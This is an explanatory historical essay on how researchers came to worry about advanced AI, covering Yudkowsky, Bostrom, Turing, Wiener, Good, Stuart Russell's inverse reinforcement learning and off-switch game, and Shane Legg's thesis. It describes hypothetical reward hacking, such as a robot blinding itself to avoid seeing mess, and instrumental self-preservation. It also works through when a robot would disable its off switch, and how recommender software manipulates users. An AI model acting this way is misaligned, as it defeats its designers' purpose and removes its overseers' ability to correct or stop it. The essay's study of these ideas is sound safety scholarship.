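# How machine learning researchers came to worry about advanced AI

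## The possible sources of concern and how to tell them apart

AI safety concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including by escaping human control, and that researchers should work to prevent it. Several of the people who built today's learning systems now hold this belief, and how they came to it has long been disputed. It may come partly from rationalist writing, meaning the essays, papers and forum posts on AI risk by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the community around him. It may also come partly from warnings that circulated in computing long before Yudkowsky, and partly from what researchers learned by building and measuring their own systems.

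The main figures enter the story at these dates:

- **1994:** Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts to write about what would follow if AI succeeded.
- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind, a London company that aims at general-purpose AI.
- **2014:** The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. Russell joins the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in a Huffington Post article which, as *Mocking AI Panic* recounts, warned that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history.
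- **2016:** Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish a list of safety problems for ordinary machine learning: Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **2023:** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, begin to warn the public about advanced AI.
- **2024:** Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that he spent part of his moment of fame criticising the head of OpenAI.

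### Learning systems, objectives and weights

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes partly from data or practice, where an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote out line by line. The checkers programs of the 1950s are about the simplest case. The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how they worked: Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a machine that judges each possible move on a handful of features, such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces. In the simplest version it multiplies each feature *f* by a number *w*, the feature's weight, and adds up the results:

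score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The machine plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops, reviews the record of past games, and calculates which weights would have matched the won games better than the lost ones. It then resumes play with the new weights.

A neural network applies the same idea with vastly more numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training repeatedly nudges them in whichever direction improves the objective, a quantity the designer has chosen to raise (such as a reward) or lower (such as an error rate). What the network learns is stored in the weights, but people can't read it directly from them.

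The objective is a formal stand-in for what the designer wants, and the two can differ. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot could earn a high reward by disabling its own vision. They called this reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

### Rationalist writing

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, in 2000. The institute first aimed to build a safe superhuman AI, and only later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. Its best-known early statement of those dangers is Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes.

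Yudkowsky's chapter begins with the error of anthropomorphism. It argues that "AI" covers an enormous space of possible minds, of which human minds occupy a tiny corner, so our intuitions about what a mind will want are of no use for the rest. It also argues that we can't infer what a system will do from how powerful it is. Yudkowsky called that inference the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the example of concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. He applied this criticism to predictions of both doom and plenty. Instead of attributing human motives to an AI, he described it as an "optimization process", a system that steers the world into a narrow range of outcomes. Whether such a system is good or bad for people depends on which outcomes it steers toward, and he used the name Friendly AI for the missing science of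 choosing them well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw two ways to fail at building a friendly AI. A philosophical failure is successfully building the wrong thing. A technical failure is code that doesn't do what its author believes it does. He illustrated the second with an old story, which he noted may be apocryphal, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed every laboratory test but failed when the army tried it, because the tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a powerful system trained to make people smile might behave well while it was weak and later fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

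The last part of the argument is that an AI able to improve its own code might gain ability very abruptly. The analogy is to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each fission triggers 0.9994 further fissions on average, but grows without any further push at 1.0006. If AI can cross a threshold like that, researchers can't leave the safety work until the machine exists. All of this is conceptual argument and analogy, with very little about the measured behaviour of any AI system. That is unsurprising for 2008, but it limits what a working engineer could have taken from it.

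Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the case in a more academic form. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, sets out the main parts of Bostrom's argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily be kinder. Instrumental convergence holds that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. Bostrom developed this idea from earlier work by Steve Omohundro on the "drives" of goal-seeking systems. Perverse instantiation means fulfilling a goal in a way that the person who set it never intended. For example, a superintelligence told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop may turn the planet into counting equipment, because it can never be quite certain that it has counted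 correctly.

Burden notes that the argument's weak point is its assumption that an advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the best average outcome by some fixed measure. Humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't behave that way.

Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024. It was separate from the Singularity Institute, but the two had close ties. Bostrom co-edited the volume that included Yudkowsky's chapter and commented on the draft. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, also commented on it. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how sudden an AI takeover could be, and the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later published the exchange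 as a book. The forum LessWrong grew out of the same blog. Yudkowsky filled it with lessons in reasoning, partly because he had found that people couldn't follow his arguments about AI without them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), which summarised the Singularity Institute's position, recommended six works for further reading, three of them by Bostrom.

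A researcher who read only Bostrom had read someone who constantly engaged with rationalist writing, though Bostrom's own work was not rationalist writing in the strict sense.

### Older warnings inside computing

Alan Turing had raised the matter half a century earlier in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. He observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote".

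Wiener's 1960 article is closer to the modern argument, and it draws on experience with a learning system. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers machines could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener took this to mean that the machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. He granted that people might always be able to understand a machine eventually, but they might do so only long after it had acted, and then its operators "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also saw the problem of the wrong objective. If a military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, it may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener credited IBM with the checkers machines, so his experience of them was secondhand.

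In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Burden quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. By 1994 researchers were also worrying about ordinary software. That year Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how to give software agents a workable version of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people.

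### Direct experience

Evidence from researchers' own systems comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. One form is an observed failure, such as a program that found a loophole in its reward. Such a failure is hard to dispute, but a glitch in a small program is only limited evidence about a system that could threaten people.

Growth in ability is another possible source of concern. Burden reproduces an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that. Over the same years, networks went from recognising images to holding conversations and writing computer code. A researcher who watched this from the inside might well revise their idea of when human-level AI will arrive. To conclude that it will be dangerous, they would also need either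 failures in AI systems or an argument.

Concern can come from a technical argument, which starts from how the systems work and doesn't require an accident to have happened. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, so better learning alone can't fix it. Technical argument is the hardest kind of experience to separate from reading, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom made similar arguments. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper, acknowledged the extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, but said that accidents could be discussed productively without them and that they tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

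### Did one person start it?

One extreme position in the dispute is that Yudkowsky created the field almost alone. A post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, can look like strong support for this. On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in all areas. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

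But every item on that list concerns building AI, and Altman said nothing about who persuaded researchers that it was dangerous. He may also have been teasing Yudkowsky. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) treats the post as possible trolling of Yudkowsky, who said on a podcast that he had cried at night over OpenAI's creation. The post is decent evidence that rationalist writing reached the founders of AI companies, but weak evidence about the scientists.

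The opposite view is that researchers would have become worried without a movement to persuade them. Turing, Wiener and Good did, and on this view the danger would have been obvious to the people training neural networks once the networks became powerful. One objection is that the early warnings went decades without producing a research field. Yudkowsky (2006) reported in a draft of his chapter that he could find no major works on the subject to cite, although he did cite Good. Perhaps someone had to organise the field, or perhaps the machines of 1965 or 1995 were too weak for any amount of organising to make people care.

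Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012, and *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Burden credits both with drawing talent and money into the field. Because they came so close together and the effect followed shortly afterwards, it is very hard to work out how much each contributed. We can't do so from the history of the field as a whole, but we might be able to from the histories of individual people.

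### Three tests

One test is whether a researcher read a text before becoming concerned. If they voiced the concern in print before the text existed, the text didn't cause it. For example, LessWrong can't have influenced what Wiener wrote in 1960. Reading a text before voicing the concern is much weaker evidence that the text caused it, since people read plenty of things that don't influence them, and some look for a book because they are already worried.

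One way to identify the source of a concern is to look for markers, which are ideas or terms that occur in only one source. Most of the famous ideas are useless as markers because they occur in several.

| Idea or term | Early source | What it suggests about a researcher who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take control | Turing, 1951 | Very little |
| A machine pursues a badly chosen goal to a ruinous end | Wiener, 1960 | Very little |
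| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Little, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took it over |
| Friendly AI | Yudkowsky | Contact with the Singularity Institute's texts |
| Orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence | Bostrom, the latter after Omohundro | Contact with Bostrom or with rationalist writing |
| Alarm at how far neural networks improve as they grow | Work with large networks | Direct experience |

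Someone who became worried because bigger networks kept getting better was not repeating what rationalist writing said at the time. Yudkowsky and colleagues did list faster hardware and enormous datasets among the reasons not to rule out early progress, but they suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight. In his chapter, Yudkowsky had compared early faith in neural networks to alchemy.

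The terms were distinctive. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of his claims, with orthogonality and instrumental convergence at the top. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the orthogonality item too "jargony" to judge. But people also borrow convenient words for thoughts they already had, so a researcher's use of these terms is stronger evidence that they had come across the arguments than that the arguments caused their concern.

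The most important question is whether a researcher would still have become concerned without a particular source. Nobody can test this directly. The best substitutes are evidence of a second route to concern in the same person's record, or colleagues who reached the same view without the source. It also helps to ask what would have changed. Without a given book, a researcher might have held the same belief ten years later, or held it at the same time but never found paid work on it.

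### Second-hand influence and memory

Mediated influence reaches a person through someone else's book, paper or conversation. An engineer who has never opened LessWrong may have read Bostrom, or had lunch with somebody who had, and so could sincerely but mistakenly say that Yudkowsky played no part. But if any chain of contacts counts as influence, then Yudkowsky's own views on the intelligence explosion belong to Good, Turing's belong to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, whom he cited, and no one can be credited with an original idea. A claim of mediated influence ought to name the specific book, paper or conversation, with a date if possible.

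Many researchers have explained why they became concerned about advanced AI, and their accounts are useful evidence, but hindsight can distort them. Someone who changed their mind over several years has to pick out a cause afterwards, usually for an interviewer who would like a single moment. A scientist may prefer to credit laboratory results rather than a blog, and a member of a movement may remember its texts as more decisive than they were. Changes in an institution's aims can also be hard to date. Burden could not establish when the Singularity Institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and began trying to make it safe, even though it wrote about its aims constantly. A letter, preface or talk from before the change of mind is therefore better evidence than a later recollection.

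## Stuart Russell's writings from 1994 to 2019

Stuart Russell wrote about the risks of AI for almost twenty years before he began to campaign on them. His texts have dates and some have citations, so it is easier to check how his views developed than for most researchers.

Russell didn't start out worried. In *Defining Intelligence*, a conversation on the website Edge, he said he had been "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist" in his youth. At school he wrote a tic-tac-toe program that taught itself, and then, in 1975, a chess program. He had read a lot of science fiction and seen *2001*, so he knew of the idea that machines could get out of control long before it troubled him.

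### The textbook, edition by edition

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traced his central question, "What if you succeed?", to David Lodge's campus novel *Small World*, which he read after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has an answer. Russell realized that one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question.

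Russell and Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995. Its last section, "What If We Do Succeed?", pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but, by Russell's account, reached no firm conclusion. In the Edge conversation, he recalled thinking in 1994 that the benefits could be enormous, that success might bring mass unemployment, and that controlling anything smarter than yourself was an obvious problem. (He suggested imagining yourself as a gorilla and asking whether your ancestors should have produced humans.) But he didn't yet understand exactly why people would fail to keep control.

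In the mid-1990s, Russell had a question about control but no explanation of how control would fail. The question can't have come from the Singularity Institute, which didn't exist until 2000, though the explanation he later gave might have.

The second edition, published in 2003, was darker in tone. In the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, Russell and Norvig listed six risks of AI, the last of which was that its success "might mean the end of the human race". They added that if AI was likely to do more harm than good, people in the field would have a moral responsibility to redirect their research. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk appeared five years later, but the Singularity Institute had existed for three years by 2003, so the order of publication doesn't rule out the institute's influence on this edition.

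The third edition, in 2010, is where rationalist writing demonstrably enters. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduced the main passages. The list of risks had barely changed, but Russell and Norvig gave the first five a paragraph or two each and human extinction three and a half pages. They identified three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

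- It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack.
- It might have the wrong utility function, the numerical measure of how good an outcome is. A machine that minimises human suffering could decide to kill everyone, since people always find a way to suffer.
- Its learning might turn it into a system with behaviour nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious danger, and they introduced it with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion.

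They then cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which argues that designers should build friendliness in from the start while accepting that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change. A fixed utility function won't work, they explained, because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to restore slavery. They cited Omohundro's work on AI drives for the suggestion that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society. They also cited Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who had suggested that a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

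Russell and Norvig also say in the same edition that one concern is to guarantee "that what we create is really Friendly AI," again citing Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes this sentence.

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, so at least one of the two authors knew his work by 2010, though it isn't clear from the book which one. The 2008 chapter can't have given them the idea that AI might end the human race, because they had already published that idea in 2003. But Yudkowsky and Omohundro could have supplied the account of how it might happen, which Russell says he lacked in 1994. Russell later said that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers".

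### Limited rationality

The mechanism could also have come from Russell's own research. He had spent the late 1980s and early 1990s studying what it means for a machine to act intelligently.

Economists call an agent rational if it always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Russell thought this was hopeless as a goal for AI, because no computer can carry out the calculation even for chess, let alone for the real world. One of two ideas he developed to deal with this was rational metareasoning, in which a machine decides what to think about by weighing the expected benefit against the time it takes. Suppose a chess program's best move so far is worth 0.60, and another second of search has a 20 per cent chance of finding a move worth 0.70. The search is worth 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 on average, so the program should keep looking only if losing a second on the clock lowers its expected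 score by less than that.

His other idea was bounded optimality. A real machine M has finite speed and memory, so only a finite set of programs can run on it. Write V(p, M, E) for how well program p does on machine M in a class of environments E. The program to aim for is the one with the highest score:

p* = the p that maximises V(p, M, E), among all programs that can run on M

Unlike the problem of achieving perfect rationality, this one always has a solution. But someone must decide what counts as doing well before V can be computed. Both of Russell's ideas take the objective as given and concern how a limited machine can best pursue it.

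In 2019 Russell attacked this assumption. He argued that the field had taken a definition of human intelligence and applied it to machines, which count as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *their* objectives". In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he called this the standard model. It had done little harm while machines were not very capable and were mostly confined to the laboratory. A chess program isn't intelligent enough to come up with bribing the referee or hypnotising its opponent. As machines get better at achieving objectives, any error in the objective matters more. Russell's example is King Midas, who starved because he got exactly what he asked for.

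Somebody with Russell's training could work this out without reading Yudkowsky. I think the delay is harder to explain this way, because he had been using this definition of intelligence since around 1990.

 He drew the alarming conclusion from it only about twenty years later.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

By then Russell had also worked on a way for machines to learn objectives. *Retrospect and Prospect*, the closing chapter of another AI textbook, credits a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell with introducing inverse reinforcement learning.

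In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state the machine can be in. The machine looks for a policy π, a rule that picks an action in every state, that earns as much reward as possible over time:

maximise the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the problem backwards. The machine observes someone's behaviour π and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best available. That means finding an R such that, in every state s and for every action a,

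Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

Suppose a woman can walk home in 4 minutes by a path that is muddy for 2 of them, or in 7 minutes by the pavement. Each minute of walking carries a penalty of 1, and each muddy minute carries an extra penalty of m, which an observer doesn't know. The path's total penalty is 4 + 2m and the pavement's is 7. If she takes the pavement, m must be at least 1.5. If roadworks later stretch the pavement route to 11 minutes and she switches to the path, m can be at most 3.5, so the observer has learned from two walks roughly how much she dislikes mud.

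A reward function of all zeros "explains" any behaviour, because it makes every route equally good. Setting the penalty for each minute at 1 rules out that answer here, but in general the observer needs some extra rule for choosing between explanations. The observer also has to assume that the woman knows what she is doing, because if she hadn't noticed the path, the observer couldn't learn from her choice how she feels about mud.

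The method is useful wherever people find it easier to demonstrate what they want than to write it down, whether or not they believe AI is dangerous. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from 2014 or later, Russell gave it a new use as a way to align a machine's values with those of humans.

### The turn of 2013 and 2014

Russell dates his change of mind to 2013. He had been asking since the 1990s what would happen if AI research succeeded, but by 2013 he was convinced that this was "possibly the most important question facing humanity". A profile in TIME likewise dates his preoccupation with the question to about a decade before 2023.

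Also in 2013, according to TIME, an email from Human Rights Watch led Russell to campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. He told the Carnegie Council that he would like to keep weapons separate from the concern about advanced AI. Nobody expects a killer drone to be clever enough to take over the world. Russell objects to these weapons because one person could launch a billion of them.

Russell's first public statement of the larger worry is harder to date than his book suggests. He recalled first trying out his ideas in public in November 2013, before a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including universal death, eternal life and a visit from superior aliens, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. He closed by calling its arrival the biggest event in human history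 "and perhaps the last".

Russell had already used that line with his colleagues. It appears almost word for word in *The Future of AI*, his slides for a panel at the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. MIRI linked to the slides on 19 October, weeks before the Dulwich talk. Perhaps by "in public" he meant to an audience of non-specialists. The panel included Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so Russell was in direct contact with Bostrom's circle by the time he went public, and before *Superintelligence* came out.

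The most famous episode took place in Paris, where Russell was on sabbatical. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* dates it to a winter evening in 2014. Russell was on the Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. In de Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?*, Russell says the catch is that AI doesn't know what the quality of human experience is.

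De Quetteville places the episode "nearly 10 years ago", in an interview from when General Sir Nick Carter still headed the British armed forces. Carter left that post in 2021, so the Metro ride would have been in about 2012. The 2014 date is more plausible, since Russell mentions living in Paris in April of that year. If it is right, Russell was already convinced of the danger before the Metro ride, and on the train he found the beginning of a solution.

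In April 2014 National Public Radio asked to interview Russell about *Transcendence*, a film in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. He saw it in Boston and later recalled shrinking down in his seat. On 19 April he published the Huffington Post article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek. From then on he was publicly committed to the view that his field might endanger humanity.

Later that year he wrote a comment for Edge. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a report by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes him as arguing that nobody needs to prove AI will end the world, and that "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough. He granted that many of the arguments in circulation were bad, but named Omohundro's among the more substantial ones.

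Progress in the field is the most likely reason this happened then and not in 2003. Russell wrote that from around 2011 deep learning brought dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and translation, which he counted among the most important open problems in AI. His 2013 slides include the line "Progress is accelerating". Quanta Magazine's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), published soon after he drafted an open letter on beneficial AI, reported that rapid advances had given his longstanding concerns "heightened urgency". One of these advances was a network that learned within hours to play Atari games better than people, given only the screen and the goal of raising the score. Russell remarked that if a newborn baby did that, you would think it was possessed.

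This counts as direct experience only in a loose sense, because other people built those systems. Russell was watching his field as an expert, and what he saw had much more to do with when powerful AI might arrive than with why it would be hard to control.

### Machines that don't know what we want

Russell's most concrete example in *Human Compatible* is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers tell it to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, but also by changing the people, since users with more predictable tastes are easier to supply with things they will click on. Russell argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software learns to push users toward extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a very strong causal claim, but he doesn't need it to show that a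 system can acquire an incentive to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. In the new definition that de Quetteville quotes, a machine is beneficial to the extent that we can expect it to achieve our objectives, not its own. The machine doesn't know precisely what those objectives are and has to learn them from us. He expects this uncertainty to make machines more controllable and deferential.

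The formal version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues published in 2016. It is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on both their actions and on a quantity θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution as it watches the human act.

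Unlike in the 2000 method, the human knows the robot is learning. For example, an owner and a robot might plant a garden. A rose is worth v to the owner and a tulip is worth 1 − v, and the robot considers every value of v from 0 to 1 equally likely. The owner first plants two roses, two tulips or one of each. The robot then plants 30 roses, 30 tulips or 18 of each.

An owner with v = 0.55 slightly prefers roses, so on her own she would plant two of them. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers roses and plant 30 more, for a total value of 32 × 0.55 = 17.6. If she plants one of each, the robot learns that her preference is slight and plants 18 of each, which raises the total to 19. When both follow these strategies, she plants one of each whenever v lies between about 0.41 and 0.59. A robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly assume she was gardening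 only for herself and conclude that v was exactly 0.5.

### The off-switch game

Russell made his boldest claim to de Quetteville, saying of a machine built on his principles, "We show that it will allow itself to be switched off." He described the principles as guarantees. A small calculation shows where the guarantee comes from and what it depends on.

A robot is considering whether to dig up an old hedge. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner would welcome this, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she loves the hedge, in which case the loss would be −15. It has three options:

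| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Digs at once, disabling its off switch | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes to dig, and lets her switch it off | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

The robot leaves the switch alone because the owner has information that it lacks. She'll stop it only in the cases where digging would be a mistake. In general, if u is the unknown value of an action, then

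E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed human decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. The result is attractive because nobody has to program in a special rule about off switches.

The case for waiting depends on the owner being right, however. If she presses the wrong button with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5e, which falls below 2.5 once she errs more than about 39 per cent of the time. That threshold gets lower as the robot learns what she wants. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that she wants the hedge gone, digging at once is worth 9.75 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.05e, so an owner who errs only 2 per cent of the time is too unreliable for the robot to defer to. This would be fine if the robot's confidence were justified, but a robot that started with badly wrong assumptions about what she could want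 might be just as confident and dig up a hedge she loved.

Russell replies that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, partly because people aren't born with fixed objectives. That helps, but the calculation requires enough uncertainty about the particular decision, and a machine can be unsure about human values in general while being certain about a hedge. Russell acknowledged related difficulties in his slides, noting that humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values differ. He took comfort in the vast amount of evidence about human behaviour, and in the need for even fairly unintelligent machines to understand what people want, which is a reason to work on the problem now.

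### Vocabulary and contacts

The mathematics of this proposal came largely from Russell's own field, but his description of the danger came from more varied sources. The 2013 panel slides quote Good and include questions about best and worst cases, but they don't explain how control would fail. Russell did explain this in the later slides, where he included the argument about instrumental goals such as self-preservation, used "Make paper clips" as an example of a misaligned goal, and discussed "Boxing and Oracle AI", meaning machines sealed off from the world or limited to answering questions. He named Good on these slides but gave no source for the argument about instrumental goals, which is Omohundro's. Russell and Norvig had cited the relevant paper in 2010.

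By then he was talking to people who took these arguments seriously. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as an advisory board member of the Cambridge centre. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was also present. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which sets out a research agenda, includes the Future of Humanity Institute among its affiliations. The link to MIRI was more limited. MIRI (2016) announced that it would work with Russell and a postdoctoral researcher on corrigibility, the problem of building machines that accept correction, with a $75,000 grant from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. That was three years after he had become convinced, so it can't be what convinced him.

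In 2013 MIRI said it was happy to see its work "getting such mainstream academic exposure" in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Slate Star Codex, a blog widely read by rationalists, reviewed *Human Compatible* in 2020 and treated it as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about.

Russell's writings can show the order in which his concerns appeared. He was asking about control before the Singularity Institute existed, and about extinction before Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The writings can also show where he borrowed vocabulary, but not what he read without citing or heard in conversation. Even the 2010 citations are ambiguous, because a textbook author is expected to cite the literature whether or not it changed his mind, and Norvig may have written those pages. If Russell first encountered Omohundro's argument while preparing that edition, about three years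 passed before he called the problem possibly the most important one facing humanity. Deep learning also began to work during those years.

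## DeepMind's founders and first safety researchers

Stuart Russell had worked in AI for decades before he became convinced that it might escape human control. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later led its safety work, reached a similar view as a doctoral student. He discussed it in his thesis, on his blog and in an interview between 2008 and 2011, before DeepMind was famous.

### Legg's thesis

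Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and then became a software engineer. According to the short biography in *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), an announcement of a talk by Legg, he worked mostly for American AI companies before returning to academia in 2003. One of these was Webmind, where Ben Goertzel hoped to build a general-purpose thinking machine. Goertzel, Legg's former employer, later became an adviser to the Singularity Institute and knew its arguments well, but he rejected its most alarming claims in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben.

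Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), at the University of Lugano in June 2008. In the last chapter, he argued that the human brain is nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. Microchip wires carry signals about four million times faster than nerve fibres, and a machine can fill a building and copy what it knows straight into another machine. He estimated the brain's capacity at roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁵. He expected a sufficiently powerful computer within about ten years, even if this estimate was a hundred times too low.

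Legg then quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and argued for starting early. He reasoned that people debated racial and sexual equality for centuries, so we can't expect quick answers about superintelligent machines, and that by the time such machines look imminent it will be too late to think the matter through. His argument holds even if there is only a small probability that the machines arrive in the foreseeable future, and he didn't claim that disaster was likely.

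Legg had come across rationalist writing by this point. He described the Singularity Institute as perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, and he discussed Yudkowsky's documents on "Friendly AI", while pointing out that none had appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. The institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize after he completed the thesis, so the prize can't have influenced the chapter, though his reading could have. Still, he could have written nearly all of it without Yudkowsky, since his case rests on hardware and on Good, and he also named Bostrom, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the astronomer Martin Rees as people who had warned about AI.

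### The theory of ideal agents

Most of the thesis is about a mathematical theory of perfectly intelligent agents that Legg learned from his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. The theory starts with work on prediction by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s.

Suppose a machine has seen the digits 010101 and must predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program whose output begins with those digits and gives each ℓ-bit program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If "repeat 01 forever" takes 10 bits and "print 010101, then only ones" takes 17, the first gets 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of the second. With only these two candidates, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 128/129, or about 99 per cent. When the next digit arrives, the method discards the programs that got it wrong. Solomonoff showed that these predictions become accurate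 very quickly if a computer could simulate the source of the data.

In the late 1990s Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and a numerical reward from its environment. It treats every program that fits its past experience as a possible description of the world, weights these programs as Solomonoff did, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check. Legg described it as mainly a theoretical tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines.

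If AIXI is the ideal, it should be possible to score other agents on the same scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extracted the common features of many experts' informal definitions of intelligence and turned them into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. An agent is more intelligent the better it does across many environments, with simpler environments counting more.

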